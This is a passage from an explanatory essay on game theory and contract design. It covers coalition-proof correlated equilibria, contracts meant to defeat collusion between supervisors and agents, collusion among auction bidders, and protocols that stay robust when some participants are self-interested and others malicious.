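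Moreno and Wooders therefore let the players agree on a correlated strategy p, which gives each combination of actions a its probability p(a). They picture a mediator who draws a combination and posts each player their own action in a sealed envelope. A group M deviates by sending its unopened envelopes to a mediator of its own, who reads the instructions bₘ and replaces them with aₘ with probability η(aₘ | bₘ). Everyone else follows the original instructions, so the result is a new correlated strategy,

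p′(a) = Σ p(bₘ, a₋ₘ) · η(aₘ | bₘ), summed over every possible bₘ.

Any such deviation by a single player counts as self-enforcing. A larger group's deviation p′ is self-enforcing if no smaller group within it has a self-enforcing deviation from p′ that gives each of its members a higher expected payoff than p′ does. A coalition-proof correlated equilibrium is a p from which no group has a self-enforcing deviation that gives each of its members a higher expected payoff than p does.

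In matching pennies, the agents' shared coin against the principal's own fair coin meets this condition. An agent who deviates alone is certain to lose. The principal averages 0 with either face, and the agents together can't average more than 0 against a fair coin. The principal can't form a coalition with either agent, because whatever helps an agent hurts the principal. No group therefore has a profitable deviation, self-enforcing or not, so this is a strong correlated equilibrium.

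It is also the game's only coalition-proof correlated equilibrium. If the principal favoured heads even slightly, the agents would gain by both playing heads, and the principal would likewise exploit any bias in the agents' play by choosing the opposite face. A principal who faces two agents with common interests should therefore expect a payoff of 0 and keep the result of the coin flip secret from them.

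Conversation can often replace the mediator. Moreno and Wooders describe two firms deciding whether to enter a market with room for one. If both enter, they lose 2 each. If one enters, it gains 1 and the other loses 1, and if neither does, both get 0. When each enters with probability 1/2, they average −1/2. That is a coalition-proof Nash equilibrium, but the firms can raise their average to −5/16 by making one round of simultaneous announcements and following a rule for what to do after each pair of announcements. Shared signals can therefore break old agreements as well as create new ones. With more players, conversation is a less reliable substitute for a mediator. Heller (2010), in *Minority-proof cheap-talk protocol*, constructs a protocol that resists joint deviations by fewer than half the players, and shows that in general no protocol can resist deviations by half of them.

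### When a coalition-proof agreement exists

A coalition-proof correlated equilibrium always exists in two-player games. For games with more players, Moreno and Wooders give a sufficient condition. An action is strictly dominated if the player has another action, or a random mix of others, that gives a higher payoff whatever the other players do. The condition considers only the actions that survive repeated deletion of strictly dominated ones, including any that become dominated after earlier deletions. A correlated strategy that uses only the surviving actions is coalition-proof if it is at least as good for every player as any other correlated strategy that uses only those actions.

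The reason is that a group can't sustain a plan that uses a deleted action, since one member would do better by quietly replacing it. Self-enforcing plans therefore use only the surviving actions, and by assumption no outcome of those actions gives any player a higher payoff than the proposed one. If deletion leaves just one action per player, as in the prisoner's dilemma, that outcome is coalition-proof. A principal can aim for this when setting payments. The condition is not necessary, though. In matching pennies, no action is dominated and the players disagree about which outcome is best, yet an equilibrium exists.

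Sometimes no agreement holds without enforcement. Moreno and Wooders borrow an example from Einy and Peleg that amounts to choosing partners. Each of three agents names one of the other two. If two name each other, one gets 3, the other gets 2, and the agent left out gets 0. Agent 1 gets the 3 when paired with agent 2, agent 2 when paired with agent 3, and agent 3 when paired with agent 1. If no two name each other, everyone gets 0.

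Suppose the three agents reach an agreement that none of them would break alone, and agent 1 does worst under it. Agent 1 then averages at most 5/3 and agent 3 at most 13/5. If they name each other instead, agent 1 gets 2 and agent 3 gets 3. This new pact holds because agent 3 can't get more than 3, and agent 1 would average at most 5/3 by going back to naming agent 2. The same argument works with the roles rotated if another agent does worst. Every agreement therefore fails, so a principal can't use this analysis to predict what the agents will do.

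*Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2026) responds by looking for the least unstable arrangement. It considers the most each group could gain per member by deviating, and chooses the correlated strategy that makes the largest of these gains as small as possible. Such a strategy always exists. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the two agents could toss a shared coin, cooperate on heads and defect on tails. If one agent always defects instead, it gains 1/2 on average, and if both always cooperate, each gains 1/2 on average. No arrangement brings the largest gain per member below 1/2.

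But this measure counts the pair's gain from cooperating even though neither would stick to the agreement, and it lets members redistribute their gains. It therefore suits agents who can make binding deals better than agents who can't. Liu and colleagues also prove that approximating it even fairly closely is NP-hard in general, and so probably infeasible for large games, though their algorithm is practical when each agent's actions affect only a few others.

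### Deals before and after the instructions arrive

Moreno and Wooders assume that groups plan their deviations before any player learns their instruction. Einy and Peleg (1992), in *Coalition-Proof Communication Equilibria*, assume that groups plan them after each player has learned their own instruction. Under Einy and Peleg's test, a deviation must also benefit every member for every set of instructions the group might have received.

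Einy and Peleg's test and Moreno and Wooders' test can give different results in the game of chicken, where two drivers can each yield or push on. If both yield, they get 6 each. If only one yields, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 7. If neither yields, both get 0. Suppose they agree to give probability 1/3 to each of the three outcomes in which somebody yields, so each driver expects 5. Before the draw, both would rather raise the probability that both yield to 1/2 and cut the other two to 1/4 each. This is also an equilibrium and gives each driver an expected 5.25, so the first agreement fails Moreno and Wooders' test. After the draw, a driver told to push on expects 7, the highest payoff in the game, and won't renegotiate, so the first agreement passes Einy and Peleg's test.

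It can also go the other way. Heller (2009), in *All-Stage Strong Correlated Equilibrium*, gives an example in which the first agent picks a row and the second picks a column:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 6, 6 | −2, 0 | 0, 7 |
| Middle | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

The agents agree to play top left with probability 1/2, and middle left and middle centre with probability 1/4 each, for an average of 4. If the first agent is told to play the middle row, it knows that both are about to get 2. It can tell the second agent this and suggest bottom right, which is worth 3 to each. The second agent has good reason to believe the first, because an agent told to play the top row would expect 6 and not want to change. The new deal holds because neither agent gains by backing out.

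The same swap would fail if the agents planned it in advance. Suppose they agree to play bottom right whenever the draw is middle left. If the second agent were then told to play the left column, it would know that the first was playing the top row, and it would switch to the right column to get 7. In the original agreement, the second agent keeps to the left column because the first might be playing the middle row.

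Bloch and Dutta (2008), in *Correlated Equilibria, Incomplete Information and Coalitional Deviations*, use a similar game to show that even two agents may have no coalition-proof agreement when they can make deals after receiving their instructions. In a strong correlated equilibrium, no group can gain by deviating before the instructions arrive. Heller proves that no group can then gain at any later stage, even if the instructions arrive piecemeal. The shared coin in matching pennies is a strong correlated equilibrium, so the principal's expected payoff of 0 does not depend on when the agents talk.

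Einy and Peleg's test also leaves out agents who lie together. Moreno and Wooders change matching pennies so that chance picks player 1's face and only player 1 sees it. Player 1 reports it to the mediator, who tells player 2 to match it and the principal to choose the opposite. If everyone complies, the principal wins 2 every time, and the arrangement passes Einy and Peleg's test. But player 1 can report the wrong face while player 2 plays the opposite of what the mediator says. All three faces then match, and the principal loses 2 every time. Neither deviation works without the other. The principal can prevent this loss by ignoring the report and tossing a coin, which brings the expected payoff back to 0.

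### An experiment with typed conversation

Moreno and Wooders (1998), in *An Experimental Study of Communication and Coordination in Noncooperative Games*, had people play a three-player version of matching pennies for money. Blue and Red played the pair of agents, and White played the principal. Each chose a circle or a square. If all three matched, Blue and Red earned $7.50 each; otherwise White earned $15. Before choosing, the players had 15 minutes to type messages to everyone or privately to one other player. The experimenters kept everyone anonymous so that nobody could credibly promise a share of the winnings or punish a broken promise later.

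In 69 groups, each playing once, Blue and Red chose the same figure 59 times. Independent coin tosses would have produced about 35 matches. The pair won 31 times, which is not significantly different from half but well above the quarter that the mixed Nash equilibrium predicts. White therefore averaged about $8.26, compared with an expected $11.25 against independent opponents. Moreno and Wooders could reject every mixture of the three Nash equilibria, even allowing for mistakes, but not the coalition-proof correlated equilibrium if they assumed that players chose at random about 16% of the time.

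Most of the ten failures to match came from muddled communication. In four, one player seems to have proposed a last-minute change that left the other unsure what to do. In three, a player chose a different figure from the one agreed. The paper's transcript shows one of these three cases. The pair spent most of their time debating whether White would see through a bluff. Red insisted on the circle and Blue agreed, but Red then chose the square. Practice helped a great deal. When other subjects played three times, with a new partner each time, pairs failed to match in only one of the 40 plays after the first round.

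The experiment is good evidence that people who can talk will act as one when their interests coincide. We can learn little from it about whether they can tell a self-enforcing agreement from a fragile one, because neither Blue nor Red could gain by betraying the other. Testing that would require a game more like the solver and checker's, where one partner gains by informing on the other.

### What the definitions leave out

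A deviation counts only if every member of the deviating group strictly gains, so the definitions may not predict what an indifferent agent will do. If the client in the wiring example drops the bonus for finding faults, and there are no bribes, the inspector earns 10 whatever happens. Sound work with honest reporting is then coalition-proof, but so is shoddy work with a clean report, because switching from one to the other never benefits both agents. The client can't tell which to expect. The theory also doesn't cover a saboteur who accepts a loss to hurt the client, because it assumes that agents deviate only for gain.

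Under the definitions, once a group has deviated, only its own members can break the new pact, and they can't recruit outsiders. In the partner game, agents 1 and 3 deserted agent 2, who was left with 0. Agent 1 could now offer to pair up with agent 2 for 3 and 2, which both would prefer. Moreno and Wooders' test doesn't count this offer because agent 2 was not part of the deserting pair. *Universal Coalition-Proof Equilibrium* does let deviators recruit outsiders. This matters to a principal because the principal is often the outsider who can offer a wavering conspirator the most.

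In *Coalitional Rationalizability*, Ambrus (2006) objects to these limits on who may deal with whom and to the lack of a solution in many games. In one of his examples, three people vote on how to split a dollar, and any split with two votes takes effect. They also get $100 each if they all vote for splits that give everyone at least 25 cents. All three should obviously vote for such a split, yet the game has no coalition-proof Nash equilibrium, because they can't settle who gets the last quarter.

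Ambrus proposes that groups agree only on which strategies not to play. A group rules out a set of strategies if every member expects a higher payoff from the restriction than from any strategy it excludes, whatever they believe about outsiders. Repeating this always leaves each player at least one strategy, and here it leaves the generous splits. But the answer can be vague. In matching pennies, the procedure rules out nothing, since either face is the best choice under some belief about what the principal will play.

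Finally, all of these guarantees assume that agents cannot make binding deals. A deposit like the checker's would undo the guarantees. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, each agent gains only 1 by defecting, so a deposit of more than 1 would keep both cooperating in a single play. A client who relies on a pact failing is therefore also assuming that the agents have no third party to hold their deposits.

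## What does it cost to make contracts proof against collusion?

Agents who can make binding deals won't betray each other, so their principal needs a contract under which no deal is worth making. Most economic work on such contracts builds on Jean Tirole's 1986 model, which Mookherjee (2009) describes in *Incentives in Hierarchies*. In the model, a principal hires an agent to do a job and a supervisor to find out how difficult it is.

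Suppose the client in the wiring example wants ten circuits. Each costs the contractor 5 in an easy house and 6 in a hard one, and only the contractor knows which kind of house this is. The client has to offer 60, because a contractor with a hard house would refuse anything less. A contractor with an easy house also takes the 60, which is 10 more than it would have accepted. Economists call this surplus a rent.

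Sometimes the inspector finds evidence that a house is easy, such as a plan showing old conduits that the contractor can reuse. The client then pays only 50, a saving of 10. The inspector can hide the plan but can't forge one. An inspector who earns a flat salary and makes no deals has no reason to hide it, so the client pays nothing beyond the salary for the evidence. If the inspector finds evidence on 30% of jobs, the client saves an average of 3 per job.

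But the contractor can pay for silence. Let R be the rent that the contractor loses if the inspector reports, so R is also the most it will pay. Part of a bribe may go to waste, for example because the two have to disguise it as a favour. Let k be the share that reaches the inspector. The best possible bribe is then worth kR to the inspector, and the client gets the evidence only if its reward for evidence, w, is at least as large:

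w ≥ kR.

With a rent of 10 and a share of 0.8, the reward must be 8. The client then pays 8 to save 10 on 30% of jobs, so it gains an average of 0.6 per job instead of 3. The threat of collusion costs it 2.4 per job, even though nobody pays a bribe. Tirole assumed no waste, in which case the reward must equal the whole rent.

The client may be able to recover the money by lowering the salary. An inspector who cares only about average income and expects to earn 2.4 per job in rewards might accept 2.4 less in salary, and the rewards then cost the client nothing. An inspector who dislikes risk might value a 30% chance of 8 no more than a guaranteed 1.8. The client can then cut the salary by only 1.8 and loses 0.6 per job. If the salary is already as low as it can go, the inspector keeps the full 2.4.

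An inspector who can't bear any risk won't give up any salary for an uncertain reward. Mookherjee notes that such an inspector can still be worth hiring, because the inspector may find proof that a house is hard to build. The contractor wants the client to see that proof, so nobody pays the inspector to hide it.

The client can also reduce the rent. Suppose it orders only eight circuits, for 48, whenever the contractor says that a house is hard. A contractor with an easy house could falsely say the same and earn 8, so the client can get all ten circuits from it for 58. The rent falls from 10 to 8 and the necessary reward from 8 to 6.4, but hard houses go without two circuits. In Tirole's model, the principal both pays for evidence and asks less of the agent.

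### Deals made before the work

The reward works because the evidence concerns something that neither party can change. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole 1985), an earlier working paper, gives an example in which no reward works. A production engineer samples a worker's output for faulty pieces and can always understate the number. The principal has no other information about quality. Whatever the pay scale, an engineer and worker who have many faulty pieces can send any report they could have sent with few, so careful work never raises their combined pay. If they can agree in advance to share their pay, the principal has no use for the engineer.

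Real bribes are often hard to recognise. Tirole mentions workers who avoid strikes and complaints in return for a foreman's leniency, and defence contractors who hire the officials they used to deal with. No court would enforce such bargains, so like other self-enforcing agreements, they usually depend on the parties dealing with each other again. This explains why an organisation might rotate its supervisors or bring in consultants, even though outsiders are more expensive and observe less. It might also adopt rigid rules that remove supervisors' discretion, so that a foreman can't, for example, excuse an absence in return for a favour.

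### The collusion-proofness principle

A contract is collusion-proof if the agents gain nothing by signing a side contract. According to the collusion-proofness principle, the client can achieve with such a contract anything it could achieve with one that leads to collusion, so it can't do better by allowing bribes.

The proof works by copying the agents' deal into the contract. Suppose the client offers no reward, and the contractor gives up its whole rent of 10 to buy the inspector's silence, but only 8 reaches the inspector. The client has paid 10, the contractor has no rent left, and the inspector has 8. The client could instead pay the inspector 8 for the evidence and pay the contractor no rent. Both agents would be as well off as with the bribe, and the client would save the 2 lost in the bribe.

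The client can copy the deal only if it knows what the deal would be. Suppose nine in ten inspectors would report evidence without a reward, the tenth is corrupt, and the client can't tell them apart. Offering a reward of 8 costs the client 8 every time evidence turns up. With no reward, the client pays the rent of 10 only when it has the corrupt inspector, which averages 1. Tolerating an occasional bribe is then much cheaper than preventing it, so the principle fails.

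In *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation*, Laffont and Martimort (2000) prove a version for agents who don't know each other's private information. They imagine a go-between who proposes the side contract, collects the agents' reports, tells them what to say to the principal and enforces payments between them. The go-between stands in for whatever bargaining and repeated dealing would hold a real coalition together. Modeling collusion this way gives an upper limit on what the coalition could achieve.

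Laffont and Martimort let the principal ask agents about their private information but not about their side contract, and concede that this favours the colluders. If the principal did ask about the side contract, the agents would only agree on how to lie about it, and asking about that agreement would lead to another, without end. Their guarantee is also weak, because it ensures that declining a side contract and reporting truthfully is an equilibrium but does not rule out others.

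### Contracting with both parties or only the supervisor

Instead of hiring an inspector and an electrician, the client could hire only a general contractor, who would inspect the house and then subcontract the wiring. If the agents never colluded, this would have no advantage, because the client could get the same result as any subcontract by dealing with both people directly. If they do collude, subcontracting might seem better, since the client would have only one party to pay.

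Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort (2003) find in *Collusion, Delegation and Supervision with Soft Information* that the two arrangements can be equally good. In their model, the supervisor gets partial information about the agent's cost but can't prove it. The supervisor makes the agent a take-it-or-leave-it offer that sets out what both will tell the principal and what the agent will receive.

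The principal benefits when the supervisor doesn't know how much silence is worth to the agent. Suppose a client offers an inspector a reward of 1 for evidence about a contractor. The inspector's silence is worth 10 to half the contractors and 4 to the other half, but the inspector can't tell which are which. Assume the inspector receives the full amount of any bribe. An inspector who asks for 4 always gets it. One who asks for 10 gets it half the time and otherwise reports the evidence and collects the reward, for an average of 5.5. The inspector therefore asks for 10, and the contractors who value silence at 4 refuse, although both sides would have gained from a bribe of 3. An inspector who knew what silence was worth to each contractor would always strike a deal, and the client would never see any evidence.

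Faure-Grimaud and colleagues find that the principal loses nothing by leaving the agent's contract to the supervisor. By contracting with the agent directly, the principal could improve what the agent gets if it turns the supervisor down, but the supervisor would then make the agent a better offer. The supervisor would have less to gain by holding out, so the pair would miss fewer chances to deceive the principal.

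The same reasoning implies that a supervisor is most useful when they know a moderate amount about the agent's cost. A supervisor who knew nothing would be useless. One who knew the exact cost could make the agent exactly the right offer every time, so the pair would behave like a single agent and the client would gain nothing from having the supervisor.

However, the equivalence depends on there being only two possible costs and two possible signals. Mookherjee reports that Celik found a strict advantage to contracting with both parties in a model with three costs. Motta's contract lets the agent avoid supervision by confessing its cost. This removes the whole cost of collusion in both models, provided that the agents must accept or refuse the contract before they can talk to each other. Contracting only with the supervisor does not achieve this.

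Contracting with both agents is safer than contracting with only one, since a client can always offer the electrician an empty contract, which has the same effect as not contracting with the electrician directly. The exception is when a direct contract changes how the two agents bargain with each other.

### Several agents with related information

A principal can also use agents to check one another without a supervisor, if their private information is related. *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions* (Cremer and McLean, 1988) showed that a seller with such bidders can often earn as much on average as if it knew what each was willing to pay. The seller does this by making what each bidder pays or receives depend on the others' reports.

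Suppose two contractors are to wire neighbouring houses, one each. Each house is as likely to be easy as hard, and the two are the same 80% of the time. As before, ten circuits cost 50 in an easy house and 60 in a hard one. A contractor who says "easy" is paid 50. One who says "hard" is paid 60 but must also take a bet, which pays 4 if the other contractor also says "hard" and costs 16 if the other says "easy".

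If the other contractor is truthful, a contractor with a hard house breaks even on the bet on average, since 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0. A contractor with an easy house who says "hard" gains the rent of 10 but expects to lose 12 on the bet, since 0.2 × 4 − 0.8 × 16 = −12. Lying therefore loses the contractor 2 on average, so contractors who act independently can tell the truth in equilibrium, and the client pays no rent.

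The weaker the relation between the houses, the larger the bets have to be, and if the houses were unrelated, no bet would work. If the houses matched only 51% of the time, the client would need a bet that pays 245 or costs 255 to remove a rent of 10, and few contractors could afford to lose that much.

The two contractors can defeat the scheme by both saying "hard" whatever their houses are like.

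| Houses | How often | Client pays if both are truthful | Client pays if both say "hard" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both easy | 40% | 100 | 128 |
| One of each | 20% | 94 | 128 |
| Both hard | 40% | 128 | 128 |
| Average | | 110 | 128 |

A client who ignored the relation between the houses and paid 60 for each would spend 120. Compared with that, the bets save the client 10 if the contractors are independent and cost the client 8 if they collude. The contractors can collude without a go-between or much trust, because each does best to say "hard" if the other is going to.

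If the client insists on ten circuits in both houses, even a cleverer bet leaves it paying 120, the same as if it ignored the relation between the houses. If one pair of reports brought the contractors more in total than another, they could send the better-paid pair and share the money. The total must therefore be the same whatever they report, so when the reports differ, one contractor can gain only at the other's expense. The client can't let the one who says "hard" gain, or contractors with easy houses would say it too. A contractor with a hard house then gets at most half the total on average, so half the total has to be at least 60.

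Whoever writes the contract can still save money by ordering less. Laffont and Martimort study a government that decides how large a public project to build for two people, each of whom privately places a high or low value on it. When the two values are weakly related, the best collusion-proof contract makes the project smaller whenever someone reports a low value, and it leaves people with high values some rent. In this case, the government gains no protection from the two people's ignorance of each other's values, because its contract has to meet the same conditions as if they could share what they know.

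How much the principal loses to collusion therefore depends on how much it could have gained from the relation between the agents' information. Laffont and Martimort (1997) studied the case where the agents' information is unrelated in *Collusion under Asymmetric Information*, with and without the restriction that the contract treat all agents alike. Their later paper explains that the principal can avoid any loss in this case if it is free to treat the agents differently.

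### When ignorance makes a deal fail

Jeon (2005), in *Failure to Collude in the Presence of Asymmetric Information*, describes how agents' ignorance of each other can keep them from colluding. Two divisions of a firm make matching parts, and each privately knows whether its own costs are low or high. When their costs are closely related, the firm would do best, if there were no collusion, to order fewer parts when the divisions report different costs than when both report high costs. A low-cost division paired with a high-cost one would therefore like both to report high costs, since it earns a rent on every part.

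Suppose a go-between arranges this whenever it learns that the costs differ. A low-cost division then has more reason to tell the go-between that its costs are high, because claiming high costs will get it a larger order. The go-between has to pay it extra to tell the truth. Jeon argues that this extra payment exceeds what the deal brings in, so the deal fails and the firm loses nothing.

This argument applies only to deals that depend on what the agents privately know. The two divisions could instead agree to report high costs whatever their true costs are. Neither would have to reveal anything, a high-cost division would be no worse off, and a low-cost one would earn its rent on the larger order every time. This deal appears to defeat Jeon's contract when costs are closely related.

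It also casts doubt on one of Laffont and Martimort's conclusions. They argue that if two people's values for a project almost always match, the government can get close to the result it would achieve with full information. To do this, it cancels the project when the reports differ and heavily fines whoever reported the high value. But the two could agree to always report low values, which would get them the project at the low-value price without ever being fined.

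*Robustly Collusion-Proof Implementation* (Che and Kim, 2006) uses ignorance in a way that doesn't require guessing which deal the agents will try. A buyer needs a good from one of two suppliers, whose costs are unrelated and spread evenly between 0 and 1. The buyer would ordinarily hold a second-price auction, in which the lower bidder wins and receives the other's bid. It would pay 2/3 on average, the best it can do against suppliers who act independently. But the suppliers can agree beforehand who will win and have the other bid 1, so the buyer pays 1.

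In Che and Kim's auction, the lower bidder still does the job, but the buyer pays a fixed 2/3 to the higher bidder, who pays the lower bidder the amount it bid. In equilibrium, a supplier with cost c bids 1/2 + c/3. For example, suppliers with costs of 0.3 and 0.6 bid 0.6 and 0.7. The first does the job for 0.6 and makes 0.3, while the second keeps about 0.07.

The suppliers can no longer influence how much the buyer pays. Together they get 2/3 minus the cost of whoever does the job, and the cheaper supplier already does it, so they have nothing to gain by colluding.

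The agents' ignorance of each other's costs matters when the principal's best plan is deliberately wasteful, like ordering only eight circuits for a hard house. Under a contract that fixes the principal's gain, the agents would jointly profit by doing the useful work the plan leaves out. To agree on this, however, they would have to pay one another to reveal their true costs, just as the principal would have had to. Che and Kim show that these payments exceed what the agents have available to share.

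The method extends to any number of agents with unrelated information. If their information is related, the method fails for two agents but generally works for three or more. The failure with two agents is in line with Laffont and Martimort's result. With enough agents, a principal can therefore extract all their rents even though they collude.

These results depend on agents who can bear losses and accept the contract before they talk. Suppose the two suppliers have costs of 0.90 and 0.96. They bid 0.80 and 0.82, so the first loses 0.10 and the second about 0.13. If they had compared costs before accepting the contract, both would have refused to take part.

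*Modeling collusion as an informed principal problem* reaches a similar conclusion about timing. Collusion costs the principal nothing if it begins after agents have accepted or refused the contract, but the same contract is no longer collusion-proof if they can share information before deciding. In auctions, however, *Optimal collusion-proof auctions* (2006) finds that a seller can avoid any loss even when bidders collude on whether to take part, if at least one bidder stays outside the ring, there are several rings, or the best auction without collusion would fairly often leave the item unsold.

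### Bidders who raise their bids together

Sellers can also be vulnerable to bidders who collude by bidding too much. In the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) auction, bidders state what each item or package is worth to them, and the seller chooses the allocation with the highest total stated value. Each winner pays for the loss it causes the others. If v̂ₘ is the value that bidder m states for what it receives, bidder n pays

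pₙ = (highest total the others could have without n) − (sum of v̂ₘ over the others in the chosen allocation).

A bidder's own bid affects what it wins but not the price it pays for a given outcome, so bidding truthfully is the best strategy for any single bidder, whatever the others do.

Suppose the seller has two items, A and B. A large bidder values the pair at 10 and has no use for one alone. One small bidder values A at 3, and another values B at 3. The large bidder reports a value of 10 for the pair throughout.

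| Small bidders' bids | Who wins | What the small bidders pay | Seller's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | Large bidder | Nothing | 6 |
| 10 and 3 | Both small bidders | 7 and 0 | 7 |
| 10 and 10 | Both small bidders | 0 and 0 | 0 |

With truthful bids, the large bidder wins and pays 6, which is what the small bidders would have gained from the items. If the two small bidders each bid 10, they win with a total of 20. The first pays nothing because, judged by the bids, the others get 10 whether or not it takes part. The same is true of the second, so each gets an item worth 3 for free. The seller loses all its revenue, and the items go to bidders who value them at 6 in total instead of to the large bidder, who values them at 10.

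Neither small bidder would do this alone, because a bidder who raises its bid to 10 while the other stays at 3 pays 7 for an item worth 3. Once they agree to do it together, neither gains or loses by breaking the agreement. A bidder who goes back to 3 still wins for free, but its partner then pays 7. Goodwill is therefore the only reason either has to keep the agreement.

Ausubel and Milgrom, whose *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction* is the source of this kind of example, point out that the two small bidders could be one person who wants both items and registers under two names. The scheme then requires no trust. They trace the problem to bidders who value items more together than separately. If the large bidder valued A and B at 5 each, whether or not it got the other, each small bidder would have to pay 5 to win an item worth 3. When all bidders treat items as substitutes, losing bidders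 can't profit by overbidding together.

A mechanism is group strategy-proof if no group can make all its members better off by misreporting their values, whatever the true values are and whatever everyone else reports. A stricter version also forbids lies that help some members and leave the rest no worse off. The sale of A and B fails this test because both small bidders gain if they both bid 10.

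A second-price auction of a single item is proof against collusion in the sense that no lie can make two bidders both better off, since only one of them can have the item. Suppose they value the item at 10 and 8. If both bid truthfully, the first wins and pays 8. If the second bids 0 instead, the first pays nothing, but the second still gets nothing.

However, if the first bidder pays the second 1 to bid 0, both gain and the seller gets nothing. Group strategy-proofness rules out lies that reward every member directly, but not deals in which one member profits and compensates another. It therefore can't protect a seller from bidders who can pay each other, as Chen, Micali and Valiant observe in *Robustly Leveraging Collusion in Combinatorial Auctions*. It also can't protect a seller from a team, because the members share the profit anyway.

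Chen, Micali and Valiant study what a seller can achieve when any bidders may collude in any way and the seller knows nothing about their values. The seller can't guarantee itself a fixed share of what the items are worth, because if all the bidders collude, it essentially has to accept whatever price they name. Chen and colleagues therefore aim for a high sum of revenue and the winners' value for the items. Their mechanism guarantees that this sum is at least a fixed fraction of the value that the best-informed bidder would know how to achieve by allocating the items itself. Bidders who value the items little can still win by bidding high, but they have to pay heavily.

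## What if some agents are malicious and others only self-interested?

A contract that makes collusion unprofitable restrains only agents who care about profit. A client who hires ten contractors might expect most to follow instructions and a few to take bribes, but one could also be working for a rival who wants the job to fail. Treating all ten as a single adversary would cover that case, but the client would then give up every incentive that works on the others. Computer scientists have developed an intermediate approach that allows for up to k agents who will collude if they profit from it and up to t who may do anything.

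The t agents need not be hostile. Halpern (2008) points out in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* that they may have faulty computers, misunderstand the game, or want something the designer didn't think of. On the file-sharing network Gnutella, sharing files brought users no benefit and some legal risk, and almost 70% shared nothing. Yet the top 1% of sharing hosts supplied nearly half of all responses, perhaps because their owners enjoyed providing music to everyone else.

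### Resilience, immunity and robustness

Let s be the list of strategies the agents are supposed to follow, and let uᵢ be agent i's payoff. Let K be any group of at most k agents, and let T be any separate group of at most t agents.

The list of strategies s is k-resilient if no group K of up to k agents can switch to strategies s′ₖ that make all its members better off, with uᵢ(s′ₖ, s₋ₖ) > uᵢ(s) for every i in K. This is the condition for a strong Nash equilibrium, limited to coalitions of at most k agents.

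The list s is t-immune if, for every group T and all strategies s′ₜ,

uᵢ(s′ₜ, s₋ₜ) ≥ uᵢ(s) for every i outside T.

Immunity means that nothing up to t agents do can leave anyone else worse off, whereas resilience limits what deviators can gain.

Finally, s is (k, t)-robust if it is t-immune and no group K can gain by deviating even with the help of a group T. That is, there are no s′ₖ and s′ₜ such that

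uᵢ(s′ₖ, s′ₜ, s₋ₖₜ) > uᵢ(s′ₜ, s₋ₜ) for every i in K.

The right-hand side is what the members of K would get by behaving while T misbehaves. A Nash equilibrium is the (1, 0)-robust case. Every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, but many games have no equilibrium that is robust to larger coalitions or to any malicious agents.

Halpern uses a bargaining game to show the difference between resilience and immunity. If all n agents stay at the bargaining table, each gets 2. If any leave, those who leave get 1 and those who stay get 0. Staying is k-resilient for every k and also coalition-proof, because 2 is the highest payoff in the game and no group can gain by leaving. But if one of ten agents leaves, it loses 1 and the other nine lose 2 each, so the equilibrium is not even 1-immune.

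An equilibrium can also be immune without being very resilient. *Gamu Blue* (Taweel, Yıldız and Küpçü, 2024) analyses a game in which a boss gives the same computation to several contractors. In its three-contractor example, doing the work costs 10, while a shortcut costs 5 and gives the right answer half the time. If all the answers match, the boss accepts them and pays each contractor 20. If they differ, the lazy contractors pay a fine and also fund a bounty of 20 for each diligent one.

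| Number of lazy contractors | Average payoff if lazy | Average payoff if diligent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 10 |
| 1 | −16.25 | 20 |
| 2 | −1.25 | 20 |
| 3 | 15 | – |

Lazy contractors can only help a diligent one, so diligence by all three is 2-immune. No pair can make both its members better off by deviating, but if all three take the shortcut together, each gains 5 and the boss accepts a wrong answer half the time. Immunity does not prevent this because it protects only the agents whose payoffs the definition counts. A principal gets the same protection only if the definition also counts its payoff.

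Taweel and colleagues use a stricter definition of resilience, under which a deviation counts if even one member of the coalition gains. The game then fails at k = 2, because one contractor can be lazy so that a partner collects the bounty. The pair loses 16.25 in total, so this makes sense only if one partner controls the other. *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (Abraham, Dolev and Halpern, 2008) gives such control as a reason for the stricter definition, since one player on a network may have hijacked several machines or may threaten the others.

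### Replacing a mediator with conversation

A mediator whom everyone trusts often makes robust behaviour easy to arrange. In the Byzantine agreement problem, a general wants an army to attack or retreat, but up to t of its n members, possibly including the general, are traitors. All the loyal members must do the same thing, and if the general is loyal, they must do what the general wants. With a mediator, the general tells the mediator his preference, and the mediator tells everyone.

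Without a mediator, three people can't guarantee agreement if one may be a traitor. Suppose soldier A hears "attack" from the general, while soldier B claims to have heard "retreat". If B is the traitor, A must obey the general and attack. But A would see the same messages if the general were the traitor and had given the two soldiers different orders. A would then attack and B, reasoning in the same way, would retreat. More generally, agents who can send only private messages can't guarantee agreement if a third or more of them may be traitors.

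Abraham and colleagues work out how many agents there must be for conversation to replace any mediator while keeping the equilibrium (k, t)-robust.

| What the agents can use | Condition | Agents needed if k = 2 and t = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Private messages | n > 3k + 3t | 10 |
| Private messages, known payoffs and a punishment | n > 2k + 3t | 8 |
| Broadcasts that everyone hears | n > 2k + 2t | 7 |
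| Cryptography | n > k + 3t | 6 |
| Cryptography and an agreed list of public keys | n > k + t | 4 |

The results in the last three rows are approximate, so an agent may still gain a tiny amount by deviating. A punishment is something the remaining agents can do that leaves every deviator worse off than in the equilibrium, even if up to k + t agents refuse to join in. For each of the first four rows, Abraham and colleagues prove that with fewer agents, conversation fails in at least one game, though it may work in others.

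The protocols rely on secret sharing, which also helps to explain the first two rows. Suppose an agent's secret is 5. It picks a random slope, such as 3, and hands out the values of 5 + 3x at x = 1, 2, 3 and 4, which are 8, 11, 14 and 17. One point fits any secret, but two determine the line and so reveal the secret. When the agents later pool their points, the agent holding 11 reports 20 instead. With four points, the other three still lie on one line, so everyone can identify the liar and recover the 5. With only the first three points, now 8, 20 and 14, the agents can see that someone lied but not who.

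Four agents can therefore correct one lie, while three can only detect it. Detection is enough against a self-interested agent if the group can punish it, so each self-interested agent raises the number of agents required by two instead of three. A malicious agent doesn't fear the punishment and may welcome the damage. The group has to correct its lies, so each malicious agent still raises the number by three. In one of their proofs, Abraham and colleagues treat the self-interested agent as a traitor who is afraid of being caught.

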